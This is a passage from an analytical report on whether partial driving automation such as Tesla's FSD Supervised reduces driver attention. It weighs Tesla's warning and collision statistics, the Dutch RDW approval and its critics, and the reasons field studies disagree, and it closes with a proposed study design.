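Tesla also reports 67% fewer fatigue events on motorways with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Drivers may have been more alert with FSD, but the comparison depends on the company detecting fatigue equally well in both modes, and people may choose to use FSD when they are less tired. Lockouts could also distort the comparison, because if a sleepy driver loses access to FSD and carries on manually, any later signs of fatigue are counted under manual driving. In the night-time simulator experiment by Scanlon and colleagues, by contrast, people's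 eyes were closed for more of the time when the car steered.

Tesla reports that during lane changes in Europe, more than 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check before the car crossed the line. It concludes that FSD does not make drivers complacent. However, the data come from Tesla's engineering vehicles, whose drivers may watch a system under test more closely than owners do after months of use. A glance at the car's screen also counted as a check, so a driver could meet the criterion without looking at the neighbouring lane.

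Tesla admits that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic, weather or time of day. It separates the results by road type, but conditions on the same motorway differ between a clear afternoon and a wet night. Time of day matters particularly for the fatigue figure, because people are more likely to be sleepy at night. Tesla describes the results as associations, not estimates of cause and effect.

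The company also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Even if the difference is real, it reflects the car and the driver together. A car that rarely makes mistakes can have few collisions even if its driver is not attentive enough to catch those mistakes.

### How much inattention does a 2.5% warning rate imply?

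A warning rate of 2.5% does not mean that drivers were inattentive 2.5% of the time. The monitor misses some inattentive drivers and warns some attentive ones. Let q be the proportion of lane changes with an inattentive driver, s the proportion of these in which the monitor gives a warning, and f the proportion of the other lane changes in which it gives a false alarm. The overall warning rate w is then

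w = sq + f(1 − q)

and solving for q gives

q = (w − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the monitor's false alarm rate is 1%. If it catches 25% of inattentive moments, drivers would have been inattentive in about 6% of lane changes (0.015 / 0.24); if it catches 90%, the figure would be about 2% (0.015 / 0.89). These detection and false alarm rates are invented because Tesla's summary of its results does not give the real ones. The table shows what they would mean for 10,000 lane changes.

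| | Monitor catches 25% | Monitor catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive drivers | 625 | 169 |
| Inattentive drivers who get a warning | 156 | 152 |
| Inattentive drivers who get none | 469 | 17 |
| Attentive drivers who get a false alarm | 94 | 98 |
| All warnings | 250 | 250 |

Both monitors give 250 warnings, but the weaker one misses 469 inattentive drivers and the better one misses only 17. If the false alarm rate is 2.5%, all 250 warnings could be false and every driver attentive. The same warning rate is consistent with all three cases. Independent coders would have to watch video of randomly chosen lane changes, including those without a warning, to find out how many inattentive moments the monitor catches, and even then they could not see whether a driver was daydreaming.

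Changes in the warning rate are just as hard to interpret. If a software update makes the monitor stricter, warnings become more frequent even if drivers behave as before. If drivers learn to look up just before a warning is due, as Mueller's findings suggest they might, warnings become rarer without any real gain in attention.

### UN Regulation 171 and the exemptions

Regulation 171 requires Level 2 cars to monitor the driver for physical signs of disengagement, such as letting go of the wheel or looking away from the road, and to warn a driver who shows them. It also restricts what the car may do by itself. Tesla considered FSD incompatible with these rules and asked for five exemptions.

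Two of them would let the car start manoeuvres by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as the system can monitor the driver visually. One applies on motorways and the other elsewhere. A third would let the car start a manoeuvre whatever the monitor had detected about the driver's state, even during or just after a warning. The last two concern how hard the car may corner and when it may exceed the detected speed limit.

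Tesla uses the 2.5% figure to support the third exemption as well as the first two. If drivers are almost always attentive before a lane change, there is little reason to make the car wait for a warning to end. However, the rule matters most in the few cases where the driver is not attentive, and an average over all lane changes gives little information about those cases.

EU law allows a member state to approve new technology that does not comply with the harmonised rules. The approval is at first valid only in that country, but other member states can recognise it. Approval for the whole EU needs a qualified majority in a committee of member states. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) gives this majority as at least 15 of the 27 countries with 65% of the population.

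### Why the Dutch authority approved FSD

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD on 10 April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are available. Drivers who seem inattentive get warnings, and those who remain inattentive temporarily lose access to the system.

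RDW argued that FSD, used correctly, contributes to road safety because it supports the driver. It also wrote that continuous strict monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* claimed only that FSD was "at least as safe". Both claims rely on the monitoring, but neither statement gives figures for how often it detects an inattentive driver.

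Tesla's lane-change figures come from a different version of its software than the European one. According to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026), Tesla must have RDW check any significant update to the European version in advance, and that version monitors drivers more strictly than the American one. European drivers might therefore get more warnings than American drivers for the same behaviour, or change their behaviour to avoid warnings. RDW warns that the two versions are not comparable.

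RDW published its June explanation after a debate in the Dutch parliament. Reuters had reported that Tesla gave RDW and Swedish regulators safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. AutoWeek's *Tesla heeft misleidende informatie aan RDW gegeven voor* describes one objection, that Tesla counted only crashes in which airbags had gone off and compared them with general American figures that included milder crashes. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* that Vincent Karremans, the infrastructure minister, refused to pause or reopen the approval.

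Karremans told parliament Tesla's statistics had not formed the basis of the approval, according to CNA's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. RDW's explanation shows that it used some data from Tesla but checked how the company had collected and analysed them. RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe.

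RDW's comparison of recent Teslas without FSD and test vehicles with it is much better evidence about how the car drives than about how owners supervise it. The people in the test vehicles were presumably testing the system, which gave them a reason to watch it that an owner driving to work doesn't have.

### The European Transport Safety Council's questions

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels organisation that campaigns for safer roads, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks how the monitor determines whether a driver's hands are available, whether one free hand is enough, and what happens when the driver is holding a phone. The phone question matters because holding a device delays a take-over even if the driver is watching the road.

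ETSC also asked for evidence that the monitoring works, and asked how hands-off driving affects reaction times. It wanted to know how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely too much on the system over days, weeks or months. Its other questions covered night driving, testing in other countries, compliance with Regulation 171 and monitoring after approval.

RDW answers some of these questions in its June explanation, although it is responding to the parliamentary debate and not to ETSC. It describes the tests in general terms and says Tesla must now report monthly instead of yearly. It does not explain how the monitor determines whether hands are available, and it gives no reaction times or assessment of over-reliance. RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

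ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that drivers supervise a system less well the more capable it seems, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. The first claim is plausible and fits the crashes on Volvo's track, but the field studies do not consistently show attention falling with experience, and none compared more and less capable systems with everything else the same. The second claim is hard to dispute, since no monitor can detect every lapse.

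ETSC also objects that FSD goes beyond even the next set of amendments to Regulation 171, because it combines hands-off driving with manoeuvres started by the car in towns and on rural roads. ETSC wants the European Commission to hold public discussions before member states vote.

### Eight months on Dutch roads

According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands by mid-June without any "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. Tesla's count up to 5 June includes three collisions, so RDW either did not consider them relevant or was not counting the same events. CNA reports that RDW could not immediately confirm Tesla's figures.

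AutoWeek's *Zelfrijdende Tesla's in Nederland 3,5 keer minder vaak* gives the details of Tesla's count:

| | With FSD | Without FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0 collisions in 16.6 million km | 33 in 158.7 million km |
| Other roads | 3 collisions in 7.0 million km | 109 in 152.9 million km |

At the collision rate for driving without FSD, cars using FSD would have had about 3.5 collisions on motorways and five on other roads over the distances they drove. They had none on motorways and three on other roads. The difference on other roads could easily be chance. Having no motorway collisions would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so that result is more suggestive, but the figures do not show whether the two groups drove in similar traffic and weather. Tesla claimed 3.4 times fewer motorway collisions with FSD but did not explain how it got that figure. It may have divided the expected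 3.5 by one because it could not divide by zero.

In September, Tesla again reported fewer collisions with FSD than in manual driving, this time after 100 million kilometres in Europe, according to Pitane Blue's *Na 100 miljoen kilometer* (2026). At the end of November, RDW told the Dutch broadcaster BNR that there had still been no relevant incidents that required it to intervene. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) points out that the system may nevertheless have made mistakes and drivers may have had to take over. The announcement included no figures for the distance driven or the number of driver interventions.

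These results are reassuring about crashes, but they provide little evidence about drivers' attention. The lack of incidents would show good supervision if FSD made many mistakes and drivers corrected them all, but if it made hardly any, drivers could have been inattentive for much of the time without consequences.

RDW has meanwhile approved stricter monitoring. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that drivers will get earlier warnings, must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and will incur a full violation for inattention during a manoeuvre. The manoeuvre rule partly addresses the concern behind Tesla's third exemption, although it penalises the driver and does not stop the car from starting the manoeuvre. The changes will also make warning rates before and after the update hard to compare.

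In Europe, Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. By December, the Netherlands and 11 other EU countries had authorised it. Autoblog.nl's *We hebben goed nieuws over Tesla. Dat mag ook wel eens!* reported that a vote on EU-wide approval might take place on 15 December.

### The American investigations

NHTSA had two active investigations into FSD when ETSC wrote to RDW in April. One concerns whether the system detects when glare or something else impairs its cameras, and then warns the driver properly. NHTSA had recently escalated it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The other, then still a preliminary evaluation, concerns traffic violations such as driving through red lights.

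Both investigations concern mistakes that an attentive driver is supposed to catch, though neither is mainly about drivers' attention. If the cameras are impaired and the car gives no warning, the driver has to notice the problem from the way the car drives or from a hazard it has missed. Monitoring helps only by making it more likely that the driver is looking at the road at that moment.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, concluded in March 2026 that over-reliance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. BlueCruise is approved for motorways in several European countries.

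While Europe tightened its monitoring, Tesla relaxed the reminders for FSD drivers in the United States, according to UA.News. Musk had told shareholders that the company would soon effectively let drivers text while using FSD, and later wrote that this depended on the situation on the road. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, and the driver remains responsible for the car. UA.News reported in November that NHTSA, as part of its analysis of FSD crashes in poor visibility, had asked Tesla to explain Musk's post about texting, along with other marketing claims.

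## Why the studies disagree

After a few weeks with Pilot Assist, two of Reagan's three groups were doing more non-driving tasks than at the start. Cooper's commuters used partial automation for longer, yet on most measures they were no more distracted than on days when they had to drive without it. In many laboratory experiments, however, attention falls within a single drive. Eight explanations could account for some of these differences. Several may be true at once, and one that explains the difference between laboratory and road results may not explain why two field studies disagree.

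### What the researchers measured

Attention has several components, and one can change while another stays the same. If one study records where drivers look and another records how quickly they respond to a signal, their results can differ without either being wrong.

Measures often disagree within the same group of people. After weeks of practice, McDonnell's commuters responded faster on one motorway, but their brain activity showed no clear change. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe experiments in which drivers missed changes to traffic signs even though they had been told to look for such changes. In the simulator study by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, by contrast, drivers looked away more with automation on but also took in more of what was beside the road.

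Researchers also score the same glance in different ways. Vasta and Biondi counted a glance at the instrument panel as irrelevant to driving. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) treated more glances at the panel as a sign of better monitoring, because the panel shows whether the automation is on. A driver who checks the panel more often would seem less attentive in the first analysis and more attentive in the second.

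Some researchers use software for the scoring, but it also makes mistakes. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a test of four algorithms that try to detect distraction from glances, speed and steering. The algorithms were correct only about half the time when drivers were not distracted, and one algorithm's accuracy fell to 30% when distraction was high.

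But studies that used the same kind of measure also disagree. Dunn and colleagues coded owners and borrowers for the same kinds of tasks and got opposite results for the two groups. Ebel and colleagues cite a naturalistic study from Virginia in which drivers spent less time looking at things related to driving when Level 2 was on, whereas the borrowers in NHTSA's study looked away about as much with it on as with it off.

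### Minutes, drives and weeks

Attention may decline within one drive and change over weeks for separate reasons. Long monitoring could reduce attention during each drive, while practice could change how the driver watches on the next one. A driver could then get better at supervising from week to week and still become less attentive during every drive.

This would reconcile the Greenlee experiments, in which detections fell within minutes, with field studies that found little change over weeks, but it does not explain why the field studies disagree with one another. If automation steadily reduced attention, Cooper's trials, which lasted up to eight weeks, should have shown a larger effect than Reagan's, which lasted four.

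Counting drives instead of weeks helps explain the disagreement a little. Nkusi and colleagues had people drive the same simulated city route five times over 9 to 13 days. In the group whose automation worked flawlessly until the last drive, trust was higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. It rose slightly during each of the first four drives and slipped back between them. Nkusi and colleagues also describe a field test of a simpler system, in which 15 drivers' trust settled by the fifth drive.

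If drivers pay less attention as they trust the car more, they may do most of their adapting in the first week of commuting, as Reagan's group C perhaps did. But the drivers in the simulator trusted the car more without spending more time looking away from the road, so attention may not depend closely on trust.

### Instructions and danger

Automation frees some of drivers' attention, and an experimenter's instructions affect where they direct it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that drivers look at the speedometer more often when holding a set speed takes priority over following the car ahead. Differences in instructions could explain the mixed effects on situation awareness in the 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues.

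Instructions can also give participants conflicting goals. Nkusi and colleagues reminded participants before every drive that they had to monitor the car, but also asked them to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make the journey as comfortable as possible. A tablet for quizzes and videos was within reach. Participants looked away from the road about 20% of the time. They might have looked away less if they had been given only the reminder.

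Clear instructions don't guarantee attention, since Greenlee's participants had no other task and still missed more hazards as time passed. Instructions also can't easily explain why the field studies conflict, because in most of them people used the car for their ordinary driving.

If people watch more carefully when a mistake could hurt them, automation should reduce attention more in a simulator than on a road. Vasta and Biondi found this pattern for non-driving tasks, but the shift in gaze did not differ significantly between simulators and roads.

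Real danger doesn't keep every driver alert. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla users, and 15 of them described mind-wandering or fatigue with Autopilot on, some to the point of nodding off. Another interviewee trusted the car too much at first, then hit debris and was frightened into paying attention. Danger may keep drivers alert mainly when they feel it, and a driver whose car rarely makes mistakes has little reason to feel it.

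### Choosing when to switch the automation on

If drivers look away more on easy roads and also prefer to use automation there, they will look away more during automated driving than during manual driving, even if automation itself has no effect. In this invented example, automation has a small effect of 2 percentage points on each kind of road.

| | Looking away, easy roads | Looking away, demanding roads | Share of driving on easy roads | Looking away overall |
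|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 20% | 8% | 30% | 11.6% |
| Automated driving | 22% | 10% | 90% | 20.8% |

The raw gap is 9.2 points, more than four times the true effect. The excess comes from the mix of roads:

raw gap = effect of automation + (difference in share of easy roads × difference in looking away between roads)

= 2 + (0.6 × 12) = 9.2 points

Comparing automated driving with a day of fully manual driving reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If these drivers use automation for 70% of their driving, 72% of all their driving is on easy roads. When they drive the same roads manually for a day, they look away 16.6% of the time. The figure for automated driving is 4.2 percentage points higher, about twice the true effect of 2 points, because the manual day includes all the demanding roads. Only a comparison on the same stretches of road, in the same conditions, gives the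 correct figure.

The example also implies that the control days should fall between automated driving and manual driving by choice. Cooper and colleagues found this order for fatigue, texting, listening to the radio and all tasks combined, but fidgeting was most common on the control days.

Both assumptions have support. Cooper's commuters used automation less in difficult conditions. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) report in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, a second analysis of the Tesla interviews, that drivers switched the system off in bad weather and on unusual or unfamiliar roads. The studies of self-regulation also showed that people look away less when driving gets harder, at least in manual driving.

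A change in where people use the automation can also look like a change in attention. Suppose the drivers in the example gain confidence and start using it on demanding roads, so that by the third month only half of their automated driving is on easy ones. The share of time they spend looking away with automation on would fall from 20.8% to 16.0%. A researcher comparing the first month with the third would see attention rise, even though no driver had become more attentive on either type of road.

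The same shift could hide a real decline in attention. If these drivers also came to look away 2 percentage points more on each kind of road, their average would be 18.0%, still lower than at the start. If they instead began by trying the system everywhere and later used it only on quiet motorways, attention would appear to fall. Cooper's commuters used automation for a fairly constant share of their driving, but the kinds of road they used it on could still have changed.

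Selective use probably exaggerates the effect of automation in field studies, but it cannot explain all of it. In most simulator experiments the researchers decide when the automation is on, and people still look away more when it is. In Ebel's data, Level 2 drivers took more long glances than manual drivers even in bends of the same type and at similar speeds.

### Who takes part

People differ in how readily they look away, so a study's result depends partly on whom it recruits. In Dunn's study, owners and borrowers had different habits even when driving manually. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) describes attention during a drive as varying greatly among individuals. People also differ in how much they use automation. The commuters in Cooper's study used it for between 25% and 99% of their motorway time.

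Comparing each driver's automated and manual driving controls for stable habits, such as frequent texting, but not for differences in how people respond to automation. An enthusiast may test the car's limits, a nervous driver may keep a foot over the brake, and someone who joined a trial for the money may behave differently from both.

Differences in how participants were recruited could explain why Reagan's groups differed from one another and from Cooper's commuters. But each of Reagan's groups had only nine or ten people, so chance could produce the same differences. Recruitment is also a poor explanation for changes within the same people over time, unless some of them stop using the system.

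### Warnings that enforce attention

If a car warns drivers whenever they look away for too long, and they obey, the time they spend looking away partly reflects the software's limits. In a car with strict warnings, attention could seem steady even as drivers became less inclined to watch the road.

Nkusi and colleagues suspect that this happened in their simulator. The car warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at once, or for ten seconds in total within any 30. Drivers looked away about 20% of the time on all five drives. With flawless automation, single glances seemed to lengthen up to the fourth drive, although the researchers did not test this trend statistically. But the limits allowed drivers to look away for up to a third of the time, so the average could still have risen.

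Warnings can keep drivers attentive only if drivers can't defeat the sensor. In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, 21 people described driving hands-free with Autopilot for longer than the system allowed. One had strapped a tungsten bar to the steering wheel, and another used a purse filled with coins.

In the field studies, drivers who received stricter warnings were not consistently less distracted. Reagan's group C had the most insistent warnings but was the most distracted. Nearly all of Cooper's commuters had cars that checked only for force on the wheel, yet they were not clearly more distracted when using automation than on control days. Other differences between the studies could have hidden an effect of warnings, but warnings alone do not explain these results.

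### How often the car makes mistakes

The last explanation has three premises:

1. Drivers learn from a car's mistakes how closely they need to watch it.
2. They keep watching a car that often makes mistakes and relax with one that seldom does.
3. The cars in the studies differed in how often they made mistakes.

The third premise is very likely true, since the cars ranged from those with early systems that only nudged the driver back into the lane to Teslas that steered for long stretches. But the field studies did not report the error rates needed for a comparison. The Tesla interviews allow a rough test, because many of the interviewees used one system that seldom surprised them and another that constantly did.

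Nordhoff and colleagues held the interviews between February and June 2022. FSD Beta was then an unfinished Level 2 system for city streets, which Tesla had released to selected owners in North America. Standard Autopilot was a more mature system for motorways. About 82% of respondents had both systems. The table shows how many people described each experience with each system, and a dash means the researchers recorded none.

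| Experience | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency, such as taking their eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Lower workload | 73 | – |
| Higher workload | – | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | – |
| More stress | – | 19 |
| Driving hands-free for longer than the system allows | 21 | 2 |

One driver claimed to have gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Another estimated their attention at about 80% of normal with Autopilot and 200% with FSD Beta. Drivers compared supervising FSD Beta to babysitting, and one had taken control 43 times on an 11-mile round trip.

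Nordhoff and De Winter report that drivers were correcting the automation's mistakes, which included steering towards adjacent traffic, entering bicycle or bus lanes, jerking the wheel and running red lights. Drivers who have experienced a few such mistakes have good reason to keep both hands ready.

The contrast fits the error-rate explanation well. Differences between people can't easily account for it, because most respondents were comparing two systems they had used themselves. But the systems differed in much more than their mistakes. City streets demand more attention than motorways, with or without automation. Respondents had also used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and FSD Beta for only eight, which gave them less time to grow complacent with the Beta.

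Tesla had also told FSD Beta drivers by e-mail that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they must not become complacent. The company chose many of them for their high safety scores. Some tested the software by looking for situations in which it would fail, and people doing that will watch closely even if failures are rare.

Drivers' choices about when to use each system may have widened the contrast further. Some drivers relied on Autopilot when they were tired or, in one case, had drunk too much. FSD Beta drivers gave fatigue and intoxication among their reasons for switching the system off. If drivers used Autopilot when they were tired and FSD Beta when they were alert, the two systems would seem to produce different levels of attention even if both systems made the same number of mistakes.

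### The limits of what drivers report

Interviews can reveal things that cameras miss, such as a driver's reasons for fixing a weight to the wheel, but they are much weaker evidence of how common those things are. The 46 people who described complacency either brought it up or admitted it when asked about their eyes and attention, so 45% is not an estimate of the share of Autopilot users who are complacent. A single researcher assigned the quotations to categories.

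People may also hide behaviour they know is dangerous, or exaggerate it to make a good story. They probably remember ordinary drives poorly, and may never have noticed their minds wandering. The 47 interviewees who said Autopilot let them see more of the traffic around them may be right, but nobody tested whether they did.

Autopilot may not have caused every habit that drivers described in the interviews. One person who read e-mails and presentations while using Autopilot had already read a newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic. It was also not always clear whether drivers were describing Autopilot or FSD. A driver who said they had nodded off "using FSD" on long highway drives is listed under Autopilot, perhaps because the driver used the name "FSD" loosely.

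The interview respondents came from Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men. A questionnaire on Level 2 cars suggests a smaller shift. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79% of respondents said they always watched the road when driving manually, and 62% said they always did with partial automation. Only 1% said they never watched it with automation on. These answers have the same weaknesses as the interviews, but people gave them on a fixed scale instead of choosing what to mention.

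### Experiments on rare failures

Improving a car may lead drivers to watch it less, because it makes fewer mistakes. Researchers noticed this problem long before Level 2 cars existed. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that some researchers use "complacency" for this pattern, in which people miss more automation failures as the automation becomes more reliable.

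Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human-Vehicle*, tested the error-rate explanation directly in a driving simulator, with automation that was 100%, 75% or 50% reliable. Participants trusted the more reliable versions more and had poorer situation awareness with them, which is the direction the explanation predicts. But the 75% and 50% versions failed far more often than any system a carmaker would sell, and the experiment does not show how much attention changes between a system that fails every 100 miles and one that fails every 1,000.

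Rare events are hard to detect even without automation. People searching luggage for weapons often miss targets that seldom appear. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) applied this finding to road scenes. Participants saw each scene only briefly and often missed hazards when these were rare. A very reliable car could therefore make its failures harder to notice, both because the driver looks less and because the driver is less likely to expect a failure when looking.

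Nkusi and colleagues came closest to testing the whole argument, because they followed people over several drives and then surprised them. For 22 participants, the automation handled every situation until the last drive. Another 23 met five situations per drive that the system could not handle, such as certain left turns or heavy rain. Four seconds before the automation switched off, the car asked them to take over.

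Late in the fifth drive, the automation failed without warning in both groups. It did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and kept going towards a construction barrier 50 metres past the sign. At the normal speed for that road, drivers had just under six seconds between the sign and the barrier.

| | Flawless automation until then | Regular requests to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 |
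| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the system's limits reacted significantly faster than those who had not. Both groups looked away from the road for about the same share of time, so a study that measured only this share would have found no difference between them. But the faster group looked at the instrument panel more and seem to have taken fewer long glances away from the road.

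There were so few near-collisions that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The researchers also ran the two groups as separate studies, several months apart, and did not assign people to them at random. The drivers who would encounter the automation's limits already trusted it less than the other group did before the first drive, so their lower trust later cannot come entirely from what they experienced during the drives.

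They had also taken over more than 20 times before the failure, while the other group had never had to, and this practice could have made them faster without making them more attentive. A request to take over also differs from a mistake, because the car detects its own limit and warns the driver. Such requests could have taught drivers to wait for a warning, as many of Merat and Jamson's participants did, but these drivers reacted sooner. This suggests that regular reminders of a system's limits may help even when they come as warnings.

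Drivers may be able to learn how a system works without making mistakes. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, people drove with adaptive cruise control in four simulator sessions. One group met only routine difficulties, while the other also met rare ones. Both groups' understanding of the system kept improving. This doesn't show that both groups monitored the system equally well, and the drivers still had to steer.

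Safety drivers, whose job is to supervise error-prone self-driving cars, stay active. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 safety drivers, who braked, steered and took over early because they did not expect the software to cope. An owner commuting to work has less training and more reason to do something else.

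A better car can be safer even if its driver watches less. Suppose a car needs help every 100 miles and its driver misses 1% of those moments, so a miss comes every 10,000 miles. A newer version needs help only every 1,000 miles. If its driver misses 5% of those moments, a miss comes every 20,000 miles and the newer car is safer. If the driver misses 20%, a miss comes every 5,000 miles and the newer car is more dangerous.

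Under the earlier formula for how often to check a system, the harm from late detection halves when failures become a quarter as common, if drivers adjust their checking well. But real drivers may reduce their checking too much.

Evidence from recent cars can't yet show which case applies. Tesla's warning counts for the newer FSD (Supervised) don't measure how attentive its drivers were, and the experiments on Volvo's test track had no comparison group driving a less reliable car. Nkusi tested a modern system that tracked drivers' eyes, but only in a simulator, and some participants still came close to a collision.

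### Which explanations have the most support

Selective use is the best-supported explanation for the conflict among field studies. Drivers favour easy conditions, and Cooper's results changed when the researchers compared automated driving with a different kind of manual driving. The invented example shows that even a moderate preference for easy conditions can outweigh the effect of automation.

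Differences in measurement certainly cause some of the disagreement, because two measures can give opposite results for the same people. They rank second among the causes only because studies with similar measures also conflict.

The car's error rate ranks third among the explanations for why the studies disagree. Interviews, simulator experiments and calculations of how much checking a system needs all suggest that it affects drivers' attention, but each comparison has at least one other explanation, and no field study has compared cars by how often they failed. If a field study found a clear relationship, this explanation could rank first.

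Differences in who takes part rank fourth, because they are hard to tell apart from chance in such small samples. Instructions and study length rank fifth and sixth, because they help explain why laboratory results differ from road results but do little to explain why the field studies disagree with each other. Warnings rank seventh, because they probably limit long glances but do not match the differences between Reagan's groups. The lack of real danger in simulators ranks last, because drivers' gaze shifts away from the road in real cars too.

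### A study that could separate them

Researchers could test most of these explanations together by lending the same model of car to several hundred commuters for three months. Each week, the researchers would pick random days for commuters to drive without automation, then compare automated and manual driving only on the same stretches of road in similar traffic and weather. If selective use explains the whole effect, the difference between the two should disappear.

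They would also randomly assign each driver to one of several versions of the software. To vary the error rate safely, they could make the car slow down needlessly or hand back control with a warning, every 20 miles in one version and every 200 in another. Half of the drivers with each version would get strict warnings for looking away, and the other half would get the most lenient warnings the rules allow. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average, with enthusiasts spread across the versions.

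The researchers would need to use the same measures for every driver throughout, including glances, non-driving tasks and responses to a signal. They would also count the car's actual mistakes as well as the planned ones. If mistakes keep drivers attentive, attention should stay steady in the group whose car makes a mistake every 20 miles and decline in the other group, and the gap should widen with the number of drives. If warnings keep drivers attentive, attention should depend on how strict the warnings are, whatever the error rate.

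Glances alone could not show whether drivers would intervene in time, so each participant would also visit a test track and meet an unexpected obstacle that the car does not respond to. Some would do this in the first week and others in the last, and a further group would drive manually. Nobody can be surprised in this way twice, so the researchers would have to compare different people. They would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share of drivers who crash. That is nearly twice as many as the 76 people who met the obstacle on Volvo's track.
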